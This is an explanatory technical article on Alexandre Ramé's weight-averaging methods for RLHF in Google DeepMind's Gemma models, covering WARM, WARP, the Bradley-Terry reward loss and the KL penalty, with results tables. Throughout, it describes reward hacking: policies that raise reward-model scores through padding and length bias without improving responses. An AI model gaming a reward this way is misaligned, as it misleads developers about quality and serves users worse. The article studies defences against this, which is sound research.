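# Alexandre Ramé's weight-averaging and RLHF methods in Google DeepMind's Gemma models

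## The background: Gemma, training on human feedback, and weight averaging

Alexandre Ramé is a research scientist at Google DeepMind in Paris. He works on merging and aligning Gemma, Google's family of open language models, during post-training. Post-training is all the training after pre-training, and it turns a text predictor into an assistant. Merging means averaging the parameters, or weights, of several trained networks to make one. Ramé led two merging methods for the part of post-training that uses human preferences. WARM averages reward models, and WARP averages the language models themselves.

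Ramé defended his doctoral thesis, *Diverse and Efficient Ensembling of Deep Networks*, at Sorbonne Université in October 2023, under the supervision of Matthieu Cord. He was also a student researcher at Google DeepMind, supervised by Johan Ferret and Nino Vieillard. In *WARM*, a slide deck from that period, he presents the project as a transfer of his doctoral findings to reward models. In a July 2024 talk with the same title as his thesis, he set out to investigate "how model merging can align towards better and safer models" (Ramé, 2024).

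Ramé works on Gemma post-training but does not lead it. Dadashi writes in *Robert Dadashi's Homepage* that he has led Gemma post-training since late 2023, from Gemma 1 through Gemma 3n, and Hussenot also describes himself as the team's leader in *Léonard Hussenot*. The most recent public evidence of Ramé's role is the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026), which lists him as a core contributor, so it is unconfirmed whether he still has the job in late 2026.

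Gemma models are smaller relatives of Gemini, Google's flagship proprietary models, and are built from the same technology, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page. They are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and train them further. The first release, in early 2024, had models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. It included code for running them but not the training data or the reward model, so outsiders can study a finished Gemma model but cannot rerun the post-training that produced it. Gemma 4 ranges from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio, and Google has replaced its own terms of use with the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Farabet and Lacombe (2026), in *Inside the Gemmaverse*, put total downloads at more than one billion by August 2026.

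### Post-training, step by step

A pre-trained model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of ordinary text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model to imitate example responses. For each prompt, SFT raises the probability of the example response, token by token.

SFT requires somebody to write a good response for every prompt, while reinforcement learning requires only a way to score responses. Ramé also argues for adding reinforcement learning because it scores whole responses instead of separate tokens and lets the model explore its own responses. The scores usually come from human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then use those choices to train a reward model, a network that assigns each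 response a number.

The standard way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ at $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-))$. Here $x$ is the prompt, $r_\phi$ is the reward model with weights $\phi$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the pairwise preference loss

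$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\big],$$

where the average runs over the collected comparisons and $y^+$ is the response that the person chose. If the reward model scores the chosen response one point higher, it gives that choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Only differences between scores matter, so the scores have no natural zero.

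The reward model then stays fixed while reinforcement learning trains the language model, which in this role has the name policy. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{anchor}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big].$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to the prompt $x$. The anchor $\pi_{\text{anchor}}$ is a reference model, usually the SFT model the run started from. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y|x))$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the anchor.

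### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

The reward model only approximates what people want. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward model's score without improving the responses.

This can easily happen with length. If the longer response was also the more complete one in most of the comparisons, a reward model can fit the data fairly well by rewarding length. Take a simple factual question and three possible responses: an evasive one, a concise correct one, and a correct but heavily padded one. Let their true quality be 0, 1 and 0.2, and let the reward model score them 0, 1 and 2. For a single prompt, the best policy under the objective above gives each response a probability exactly proportional to $\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y|x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$. With invented starting probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, the results are as follows.

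| Policy | Evasive | Concise | Padded | Mean reward-model score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor, before RL | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| β = 5 | 44% | 49% | 7% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 24% | 58% | 18% | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| β = 0.25 | under 1% | 14% | 86% | 1.85 | 0.31 |

The reward model's score rises with each row of the table. True quality rises at first, because the reward model correctly scores concise answers above evasive ones, and then falls below its starting point as padding increases. The strong penalty at β = 5 almost entirely prevents padding but leaves the policy evasive 44% of the time, because it penalizes good and bad departures from the anchor alike. Ramé lists strong KL regularization among the standard defenses and gives underfitting as its risk.

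Ramé repeatedly gives two causes of bad reward models, distribution shift and noisy labels. The shift arises because the responses in the preference data usually come from a different model than the policy in training, and the policy keeps changing, so the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. The labels are noisy because people differ in their opinions, get tired, and sometimes judge work that is beyond them. Ramé puts overall agreement between labelers at 65%, compared with 50% for coin-flipping. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy and retraining the reward model would address the shift, but he considers this too expensive to be practical. Another remedy is to average the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, but then every model has to score every response. Averaging the models' weights would leave only one network to run, provided that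 the averaged network still works.

### Why averaging weights can work

There is no general reason why averaging the weights of two networks should produce a good network. Consider a tiny network that computes $f(x) = \max(0, w_1x) + \max(0, w_2x)$. With weights $(w_1, w_2) = (1, -1)$, it returns the absolute value of $x$. With weights $(-1, 1)$, it returns the same value, since the two hidden units have only swapped places. But the average of the two settings is $(0, 0)$, which gives zero for every input. Large networks have an enormous number of such interchangeable arrangements, and two training runs from different random starts will generally reach different ones.

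Runs that start from the same pre-trained network begin with their units already in the same places, and fine-tuning tends to move the weights only a short way. For nearby networks there is a simple argument. Let $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$ be the weights of $M$ fine-tuned models and $\bar\theta$ their average. To first order,

$$f(x,\theta_m) \approx f(x,\bar\theta) + \nabla_\theta f(x,\bar\theta)^\top(\theta_m - \bar\theta).$$

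Averaging both sides over the $M$ models makes the last term vanish, because the deviations from an average sum to zero. The network with averaged weights therefore gives roughly the average of the separate networks' predictions, as an ensemble does, but takes only as much compute to run as one model. The error grows with the square of the distances between the models, so the argument doesn't apply to networks that are far apart.

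Linear mode connectivity is the property that matters in practice. Two networks with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ have it if the loss stays low along the whole straight line between them, $(1-\lambda)\theta_1 + \lambda\theta_2$ for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. No theorem guarantees this for a given pair of large models, so it has to be tested by evaluating networks along the line. Ramé credits the main findings, both from 2020, to groups led by Frankle and Neyshabur. He reports that the property held in every setting he considered and that larger models were easier to average.

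### From model soups to rewarded soups

In 2018, Izmailov and colleagues introduced a method that averages checkpoints saved along one training run. Wortsman and colleagues extended this to separate runs in 2022 with model soups. Developers commonly fine-tune a model many times with different settings, such as the learning rate, and keep only the best of the resulting models, whereas a model soup averages their weights.

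Ramé's diverse weight averaging (DiWA), also from 2022, follows nearly the same recipe but is meant for data that differ from the training data, as when a cancer detector has to work on scans from a new hospital. His explanation draws on ensembles, where averaging cancels errors that the members do not share. The models should therefore be individually accurate and make different predictions, and their weights should stay linearly connected. But runs that differ more may also end up with weights too far apart to average. DiWA varies the order of the data, random factors such as dropout (switching off random units during training), and the training settings.

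The evidence came from DomainBed, a collection of image-classification datasets that tests models on kinds of images absent from their training. Ordinary training averaged 63.3% accuracy over five datasets, and DiWA averaged 67.6%. A moving average of the weights along a single run reached 66.5%, so one run was enough for about three quarters of the gain. Model ratatouille, Ramé's 2023 sequel, made the models more diverse by starting the runs from models fine-tuned on other tasks, and scored 68.1%.

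Weight averaging has another advantage over ordinary ensembles when preference data is noisy. If some training labels are wrong, each run memorizes some of the errors in its own way. According to Ramé, weight averaging reduces this memorization by removing features specific to one run, whereas an ensemble keeps it.

Rewarded soups, from 2023, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. People want different things from a model, and training on a single reward fixes the trade-off between them in advance. Ramé and his co-authors started from one SFT model, ran reinforcement learning once for each reward, and interpolated between the resulting weights. In a summarization experiment with the language model LLaMA, one reward measured completeness and the other faithfulness to the source text. Varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 produced a range of compromises between the two specialized models, which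 a user could choose from after only two training runs. They also tried the method on image captioning, image generation and simulated locomotion. The important result for RLHF was that policies trained on different rewards could still be averaged, which the earlier experiments on supervised classifiers had not established.

### The recipe of the first Gemma models

*Gemma* (Gemma Team, 2024) describes none of this in the post-training of the first models. The team began with SFT on English-only prompt-response pairs, some human-generated and some synthetic. They chose the data mixture by having a larger language model compare a test model's responses with a baseline's.

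For RLHF, the team collected pairs of responses with human preferences and fitted a reward function to them using the Bradley-Terry model. It then trained the policy with a variant of REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that in its basic form samples a response, scores it, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The KL term penalized the policy for moving away from the initially tuned model. The team also had a high-capacity model compare the policy's responses with a baseline's, both to guard further against reward hacking and to choose the training settings. This comparison can reveal that responses are getting worse while the reward rises, but it doesn't fix the reward model's faults. The team doesn't report the value of β, the size of the reward model or the number of comparisons.

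On roughly 1,000 prompts that tested instruction following, the 7-billion-parameter model won 51.7% of comparisons against Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, a model of similar size, counting each tie as half a win. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49.6% to 53.8%, so the two performed about equally well. On around 400 safety prompts, it won 58%. The 2-billion-parameter model won 41.6% on instruction following and 56.5% on safety. The team found both SFT and RLHF important for these results but published no figures that separate their effects.

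*Gemma* lists all six of Ramé's co-authors on WARM (Dadashi, Hussenot, Ferret, Vieillard, Geoffrey Cideron and Olivier Bachem) among its contributors or in its acknowledgments, but not Ramé.

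## January 2024: averaging reward models to limit reward hacking

Ramé and six colleagues at Google DeepMind released WARM (Weight Averaged Reward Models) in January 2024 and published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. The method replaces the single reward model in RLHF with an average of several and leaves the rest of the training unchanged.

WARM addresses distribution shift and noisy labels, both of which can lead to reward hacking. A reward model may give extreme scores to text unlike its training data. Training the policy for high scores then moves it toward such text, even further from the reward model's training data. Accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to how a reward model will behave on this text, so it is hard to choose a good one in advance. When labeling, people often rely on simple cues such as length, bullet points and politeness,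 and a reward model can learn these shortcuts along with real quality.

### The procedure

The team starts with a language model that has been through pre-training and SFT, and adds a final layer that outputs a single number, the reward. They first train only this layer, a step called linear probing. Fine-tuning with a random final layer would distort the network's existing features and make the resulting models harder to average. In Ramé's slides, weight averaging matched or beat ensembling except when the team skipped linear probing.

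The next step is to do $M$ separate fine-tuning runs on the same preference data, all with the usual pairwise loss. Each run uses a different data order and slightly different settings, with a learning rate of 0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001 and a dropout probability of 5% or 10%.

The runs can also start from different checkpoints of one SFT run, a scheme the team calls Baklava. The team saves checkpoints after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps and trains different reward models from them. This requires no extra training, because the SFT run passes through those steps anyway. The name refers to the diamond shape of the diagram, in which paths spread from one pre-trained model and meet again at the average. Starting from a much earlier SFT checkpoint would make the reward model far less accurate.

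Finally, the team averages the weights:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i.$$

The runs need the same balance of diversity and linear mode connectivity as in DiWA. The team also tried averaging checkpoints from a single reward-model run, which takes less compute, but this worked less well because early checkpoints were too inaccurate and late ones were too similar to each other.

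In the main experiments, the team trained ten reward models and ranked them by accuracy on summaries unlike the training data. "WARM with $M=6$" means the average of the six most accurate models. Reproducing the method requires labeled comparisons from outside the training set to rank the models.

### The cost compared with an ensemble

An ensemble of six reward models needs six times the memory and computation of one. One of the paper's reinforcement learning runs has 3,500 steps with 128 responses each, or 448,000 responses to score. Scoring them would take about 2.7 million evaluations with the ensemble, but 448,000 with WARM, the same as with a single reward model.

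Both methods need the same training compute, since each requires all $M$ fine-tuning runs. The runs don't have to communicate, so developers can do them in parallel.

Averaging the weights loses some information. When the members of an ensemble disagree about a response, developers can treat this as a warning and lower the reward. WARM outputs a single score, which doesn't show how much the averaged models differed. Ramé acknowledges this loss but points to earlier experiments in which a plain average of the ensemble's scores often did about as well as methods that used the disagreement.

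Unlike WARM, an ensemble can combine models with different architectures or different pre-training. This matters because earlier work found diversity introduced before reward-model fine-tuning more useful than diversity introduced only during it, as noted in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026). But *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles whose members differed in pre-training and ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and several real reward hacks persisted with both kinds.

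### Why averaging weights may resist wrong labels

With correct labels, weight averaging matched ensembling about as closely as expected from the first-order argument. When the team combined pairs of reward models both ways, the accuracy curves nearly coincided. Across the plotted pairs, accuracy on unfamiliar summaries ranged only from about 75.8% to 76.5%, so averaging two models gained less than one percentage point.

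Weight averaging and ensembling perform differently when some of the training labels are wrong. The team swapped 25% of the labels, trained pairs of reward models on the result, and measured accuracy separately on different parts of the data. On the examples with swapped labels, where accuracy means agreement with the wrong answer, the weight average scored well below the ensemble because it had memorized fewer of the errors. It was slightly worse than the ensemble on the correctly labeled training examples, about equal or better on new examples of the same kind, and better on summaries from other models. In the pair the paper plots, the advantage on those summaries was again under one percentage point.

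Ramé explains the pattern with a simplified two-layer network. The first layer detects features of the input and the second decides how much each one counts. Each training run either learns a feature completely, in both layers, or misses it completely. Let $p_j$ be the probability that a run learns feature $j$, let the vector $z_j$ represent that feature, and let $y$, which is 1 or −1, be the correct label. With many runs, the outputs of the ensemble and the weight average approach

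$$r_{\text{ENS}}(x) \approx y\sum_j p_j\,|z_j|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\text{WA}}(x) \approx y\sum_j p_j^2\,|z_j|^2.$$

The square appears because weight averaging averages each layer before multiplying the layers together. Suppose nine runs out of ten learn a feature. In each of those nine, the feature has strength 1 in both layers and contributes 1 × 1 = 1. In the tenth, it has strength 0 in both layers and contributes 0. An ensemble averages these contributions and gets 0.9. A weight average first averages the strengths in each layer, which gives 0.9 and 0.9, and then multiplies them to get 0.81.

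| Feature | Runs that learn it | Weight in the ensemble | Weight in the weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, such as covering the main point of a post | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Rare, such as a quirk that fits a few wrong labels | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Common divided by rare | | 4.5 | about 20 |

Both features lose weight, but the rare one loses 80% and the common one only 10%. With $L$ layers instead of two, the exponent becomes $L$, so three layers would leave the common feature with 0.73 and the rare one with 0.008. If wrong labels mostly cause each run to learn its own quirks, weight averaging will suppress those quirks.

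The model makes the strong assumptions that features do not overlap and that a network learns each one fully or not at all, although real networks can learn a feature partly. If averaging real networks with dozens of layers removed every feature that a few runs missed, the weight average would not track the ensemble as closely as it does. The model is best used to explain the direction of the difference, since it does not usefully predict the size.

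### Biases that every run shares

A feature that all the runs learn has $p = 1$, and squaring $p$ still gives 1. Ramé gives the example of summary length. If each reward model relies mainly on length, WARM probably will too.

In the simplified model, weight averaging favors easily learned features, including shortcuts, more than an ensemble does, because it squares the fraction of runs that learn each feature. If all ten runs learn to reward length and only five learn to check a summary against the original post, the ensemble gives length twice the weight of accuracy (1 against 0.5), while the weight average gives it four times the weight (1 against 0.25). WARM is therefore better suited to random labeling errors than to systematic ones, such as a preference for long answers that most labelers share.

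Afrin and Shihab work out how much shared errors limit an ensemble, and the result should roughly carry over to WARM insofar as it behaves like one. If $J$ reward models have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of their mean error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

Averaging six models with unrelated errors cuts the variance to 17% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 58%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50%. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal an error common to all the models, since it causes no disagreement. Disagreement, the warning signal that WARM gives up, would therefore not have caught a length bias shared by all the models.

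### The summarization experiments

The team tested WARM on one task, summarizing Reddit posts. The dataset has 123,000 posts, with training summaries generated by variants of OpenAI's GPT-3. Except for one older T5 model, all the other models came from PaLM, Google's main language model family before Gemini. According to Ramé's slides, the reward models had about 1 billion parameters and the policy about 8 billion. A model with 340 billion parameters replaced human labelers, comparing each pair of summaries in both orders so that their order would not affect the labels.

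The team measured success by control reward and win rate. The control reward is the score from a separate reward model that was larger than the ones under test and pre-trained differently. This model picked the preferred summary in 80.1% of the unfamiliar comparisons. The win rate is how often the 340-billion-parameter labeler preferred one policy's summaries to another's.

In best-of-$N$ sampling, a model generates $N$ summaries without further training, and the reward model picks one. The team used $N$ up to 8 with a PaLM model on 15,000 posts, and up to 1,000 with the T5 model on 1,000 posts. WARM with two models earned higher control rewards than an ensemble of the same two or either model alone, and WARM with six models did better still. The summaries picked by six-model WARM beat randomly picked ones up to 92.5% of the time, and no other method won more than half of its comparisons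 against it. The methods ranked in the same order when 25% of the training labels were wrong.

The reward model with the second-highest test accuracy was better at picking T5 summaries than the one with the highest, which shows how hard it is to choose a single reward model. Averaging several models reduces the risk of choosing the wrong one.

Best-of-$N$ sampling optimizes only mildly against a reward model. Its KL divergence from the original model is about $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.2 for $N=8$ and 5.9 for $N=1{,}000$. The policies in the reinforcement learning experiments reached KL divergences of several hundred.

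The team trained the policy by reinforcement learning, using a variant of REINFORCE with a small KL penalty. With every reward model, the control reward rose at first and later collapsed, as usually happens in reward hacking. WARM delayed the collapse and raised the peak. The ensemble of two still led to early hacking and finished well below WARM with the same two members, a surprisingly large gap for methods with nearly the same accuracy. Ramé suggests that weight averaging makes the reward smoother, so small changes in the text change the score less and the policy has fewer errors to exploit. The team did not run larger ensembles because of the compute required, so the paper does not compare WARM with an ensemble of six.

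Going from six models to ten delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak. Ramé guesses that the last four models were less accurate. WARM also worked best with a weaker KL penalty than a single reward model needed. This is expected, because a more reliable reward model lets the policy move further from its starting point before it starts to exploit errors. With 25% of the labels swapped, WARM again kept the control reward higher for longer.

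The paper's best-known result comes from the run with correct labels, where a policy trained for 3,500 steps with six averaged reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. Both policies beat the SFT model almost every time (99.8% for the WARM policy and 98.5% for the single-reward-model policy), so only the direct comparison shows a clear difference between them.

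No people judged these summaries. The 79.4% figure comes from the same large language model that labeled the preferences used to train the reward models, so it measures how well WARM recovered that model's preferences. If the model rated longer summaries higher, lengthening a summary would count as a real improvement. Ramé cites studies in which such labelers agreed well with people, and the separate control model's scores also support the result, although it too is a PaLM model. These 2024 results are good evidence that WARM slows reward hacking in small models on a narrow task.

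### Later tests by other groups

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, used WARM as a baseline for their own method, EPPO, which leaves the reward model unchanged. EPPO penalizes the policy when the change in signal size across its last layer differs from the SFT model's, a difference they found to accompany reward hacking. They averaged six reward models for WARM, used five for each ensemble, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies, all built on the open model Llama 3 8B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that EPPO won and lost against each alternative; the rest were ties. A lower win percentage for EPPO means the alternative was stronger.

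| EPPO's opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | General instructions | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 76 / 7 | 78 / 10 | 68 / 12 | 66 / 13 |
| Ensemble, mean score | 64 / 9 | 66 / 11 | 57 / 16 | 52 / 20 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 48 / 15 | 63 / 13 | 45 / 23 | 56 / 18 |
| Ensemble, mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 59 / 10 | 64 / 12 | 49 / 21 | 40 / 24 |
| WARM | 56 / 11 | 57 / 15 | 53 / 19 | 43 / 23 |

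WARM was a stronger opponent than the single reward model and the plain ensemble on all four datasets, but the results were mixed when compared with the two ensembles that use more than the mean score. Miao and colleagues also looked for hacked responses directly and found that WARM and the ensembles greatly reduced them but did not eliminate them.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports less favorable results for WARM. It compares InfoRM, a reward model designed to filter out information irrelevant to preferences, with the same kinds of alternatives on two older open models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using four datasets each. In all eight settings, InfoRM beat WARM more often than it beat any of the three ensembles. On Mistral 7B's helpfulness test, for instance, it won 59.8% of comparisons against WARM and 40.3% against the plain ensemble. In seven of the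 eight settings, InfoRM beat WARM less often than it beat a single reward model.

Neither test compares WARM directly with an ensemble, and both were run by authors promoting a rival method. In both, WARM usually improves on a single reward model, but the results conflict on whether it matches an ensemble, so the advantage over ensembles in Ramé's experiments may not hold for other models and tasks. WARM still takes less compute to run than an ensemble, which may be reason enough to choose it when the reward model is large.

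In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that when biased responses were also the better ones, the bias grew during RLHF even with WARM or either of two other reward models designed to resist hacking.

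## June to August 2024: averaging policies, and the Gemma 2 recipe

Even with a better reward model, the KL penalty involves a trade-off. A weak penalty allows reward hacking and also lets the policy forget abilities from pre-training. In June 2024, five months after WARM, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) introduced *WARP* (Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies), which averages the policies themselves instead of reward models.

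The team compares policies on mean reward and on KL divergence from the SFT model, a rough proxy for forgetting. The policies that no other policy beats on both measures form a Pareto front. WARP is meant to raise that front, giving more reward at the same KL. It runs three stages, each with its own kind of weight averaging, and then repeats them.

### Stage 1: a moving anchor

Instead of keeping the SFT model as the anchor, WARP uses an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's own weights. After every training step,

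$$\theta_{\text{ema}} \leftarrow (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{ema}} + \mu\,\theta_{\text{policy}}, \qquad \mu = 0.01.$$

The anchor begins as a copy of the starting model and moves 1% of the way toward the current policy at each step. The starting weights make up 37% of the anchor after 100 steps, but less than 1% after 500. From then on, the anchor is mostly an average of the policy's weights from the previous few hundred steps. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it ends up from the SFT model.

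The moving average may also be a slightly better model than the policy it follows, so the penalty pulls the policy toward a good target. In the team's tests, the moving average matched or beat the policy on the trade-off between reward and KL.

### Stage 2: spherical interpolation

The team trains $M$ policies separately from the same starting model, each with its own moving anchor. The main experiments use two policies, which differ only in the order of their prompts. The change that training makes to the weights, $\delta^m = \theta^m - \theta_{\text{init}}$, is called a task vector. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) combines two of them as follows:

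$$\theta_{\text{slerp}} = \theta_{\text{init}} + \frac{\sin[(1-\lambda)\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta^1 + \frac{\sin[\lambda\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta^2.$$

Here $\Omega$ is the angle between the task vectors, and $\lambda = 0.5$ gives them equal weight. The team applies the formula separately to each of the model's 28 layers.

For example, the task vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have length 1 and are at right angles. Their plain average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.25} = 0.71$. In SLERP, both coefficients are sin 45° / sin 90° = 0.71, so the result is (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. Both results point in the same direction, but the plain average is 29% closer to the starting model.

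This matters because the task vectors contain whatever the policies learned about earning reward. Suppose reward rose in proportion to the change in the weights, and each policy alone gained 1 point. The plain average would gain 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 point, the same as either policy alone, while SLERP would gain 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 points. Real networks are less linear than this, but the calculation shows how a merged policy can earn more reward than either of the policies it combines.

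Ramé and colleagues found that the task vectors in Gemma's layers were nearly perpendicular, whereas earlier work on supervised fine-tuning had found angles of 40° to 80°. They suspect the difference arises because each policy trains on its own responses, while supervised runs all train on the same ones. The full weight vectors point in almost the same direction because fine-tuning changes them so little, so applying SLERP to them instead of the task vectors gives nearly the same result as a plain average.

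The formula covers only two policies, so the team merges three or more one at a time, which they acknowledge is not optimal. The result depends on the order. With three perpendicular task vectors, the first two get coefficients of 0.61 and the last gets 0.50. In their tests, the order had only a small effect on performance.

### Stage 3: back toward the start, and the next round

The last stage interpolates between the merged policy and the model that the round started from:

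$$\theta^{\eta} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{slerp}}.$$

At $\eta = 1$ this is the merged policy, and at $\eta = 0$ it is the starting model. Values in between are useful if KL falls faster than reward as $\eta$ decreases. Using the first-order approximation, the team shows that in the first round the KL at $\eta$ is at most $\eta$ times the merged policy's KL. Based on their measurements, they also assume that the policy keeps at least a fraction $\eta$ of the reward gain. In practice, KL was almost proportional to $\eta$, and the policy kept more than a fraction $\eta$ of the reward gain.

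Each run in the next round starts from the model at $\eta = 0.3$, with a fresh copy of it as its moving anchor, and the team merges and interpolates again. After the final round, they interpolate between the original SFT model and the last merged policy, which gives developers a range of trade-offs to choose from without further training.

$\eta$ works much like a learning rate. Starting the second round from $\eta = 0.5$ gave better results at high KL, while 0.3 was better below a KL of about 65. Smaller values of $\eta$ thus suit a developer who can run more rounds.

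### The experiments on Gemma 7B

The team trained Gemma 7B on conversation prompts with a variant of REINFORCE, using a batch size of 128 and up to 9,000 steps per run. The WARM experiments used a larger control model to check for reward hacking, but that was not possible here because the team was already using the largest reward model available. The curves of reward against KL therefore do not show whether a higher reward reflects real improvement or hacking, and the team acknowledges that the reward model is accurate only near the SFT model.

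Without a KL penalty, the reward rose quickly, but KL reached 200 after about 1,000 steps and the team stopped the run. With the SFT model as a fixed anchor, the reward leveled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01. With the moving anchor and β = 0.1, the reward kept rising and the front was better overall, although the fixed anchor with β = 0.01 matched it at low KL. Halving μ or doubling β improved the front slightly but slowed training.

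Merging two policies with SLERP produced a higher reward than either had alone, with the peak at an even split, but slightly raised KL. Plain averaging gained less reward and mainly lowered KL. At an even split, the two methods give the same direction within each layer, so part of the difference is the length of the weight change. To test this, the team stretched the plain averages to as much as twice their length. The stretched averages performed about as well as SLERP at low KL but still seemed to lag where rewards were highest.

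Interpolating back toward the SFT model gave better trade-offs than any point along the individual training runs, and merging up to five policies improved them further. Interpolation gained much less with one run than with several separate runs, and first averaging four checkpoints from the single run did not help.

The team then ran five rounds with two policies each. The front improved every time, but by less in later rounds. To evaluate the policies on something other than the reward, the team compared the policies' responses with those of two versions of Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B, open models from the French company Mistral. A response rated slightly better, better or much better earned 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points, the corresponding worse ratings lost the same amounts, and a tie scored zero.

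| Policy | Against Mixtral 8x7B | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mistral 7B v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.0 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Moving anchor only, no merging | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

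The moving anchor alone only matched Gemma 1.1. The first full round added 0.05 to 0.07 points to that, and the next two rounds added another 0.03 to 0.05. These gains are modest. A policy would gain 0.05 points by turning one tie in ten into a "slightly better." After the third round the scores stopped improving, even though the reward was still rising. The paper gives no margins of error and does not specify whether people or a language model did the rating.

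The differences on standard benchmarks were larger.

| Benchmark | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP, round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP (coding) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH (harder math) | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| Big Bench Hard (general reasoning) | 53.1 | 58.8 |

These scores show that the WARP policy achieved its higher reward without losing general ability compared with Gemma 1.1. They are weaker evidence that merging itself helped, because the paper reports no benchmark scores for the SFT model or for a policy trained without merging. Some of the 11-point gain on GSM8K could come from the reward model, the prompts or the starting model.

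### The cost and the admitted limits

The first round took 9,000 steps per run, the next two took 7,000, and the last two took 5,000. With two runs per round, the three-round policy needed 46,000 training steps, about five times as many as a single 9,000-step run. All five rounds needed 66,000. As with WARM, the runs within a round can proceed in parallel, and the finished model takes no more compute to use than an unmerged one. Ramé and colleagues call the extra training compute "a feature rather than a bug," since it gives developers a way to use more compute to get a better policy after pre-training. But they do not compare WARP with a single run that uses the same total compute, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires merging.

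WARP also leaves some reward hacking in place. Responses grew longer as KL rose, and third-round policies produced longer responses than first-round ones at the same KL. The team attributed this to reward models that score long answers higher, a shared bias that averaging cannot remove. To counter it, they trained one policy with a penalty of 0.0005 times the response's length and merged it with a policy trained without the penalty. The merged policy produced shorter responses and had a better trade-off between reward and KL, probably because the two policies differed more.

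RLHF also reduces the variety of a model's responses. The further a policy moved from the SFT model, the more similar its responses to the same prompt became. Interpolating back recovers some of the variety but gives up some reward. The team cautions that WARP improves only policy optimization, and that developers who repeat it for many rounds would need to check safety as they go.

Ramé announced the method on June 25, 2024, on *WARP*'s page at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wrote that it "allows the training of a Gemma LLM surpassing all previous releases." The previous releases at the time were versions 1.0 and 1.1, and the comparisons with Mistral's models support his statement for Gemma 7B. He did not mention Gemma 2 in the post, and it came out two days later.

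### The Gemma 2 recipe

The Gemma 2 models have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024), post-training began with SFT on English prompts, with responses written mostly by a larger teacher model. The team also used distillation on the smaller model's own responses, training it to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

The team then ran RLHF on the same prompts, with an unnamed algorithm similar to Gemma 1.1's. The new reward model was an order of magnitude larger than the policy and more attuned to conversation, especially over several turns. Nothing in the description suggests that it was an average of several reward models, and the reference list does not include WARM. Like averaging, using a much larger reward model can make scores more reliable.

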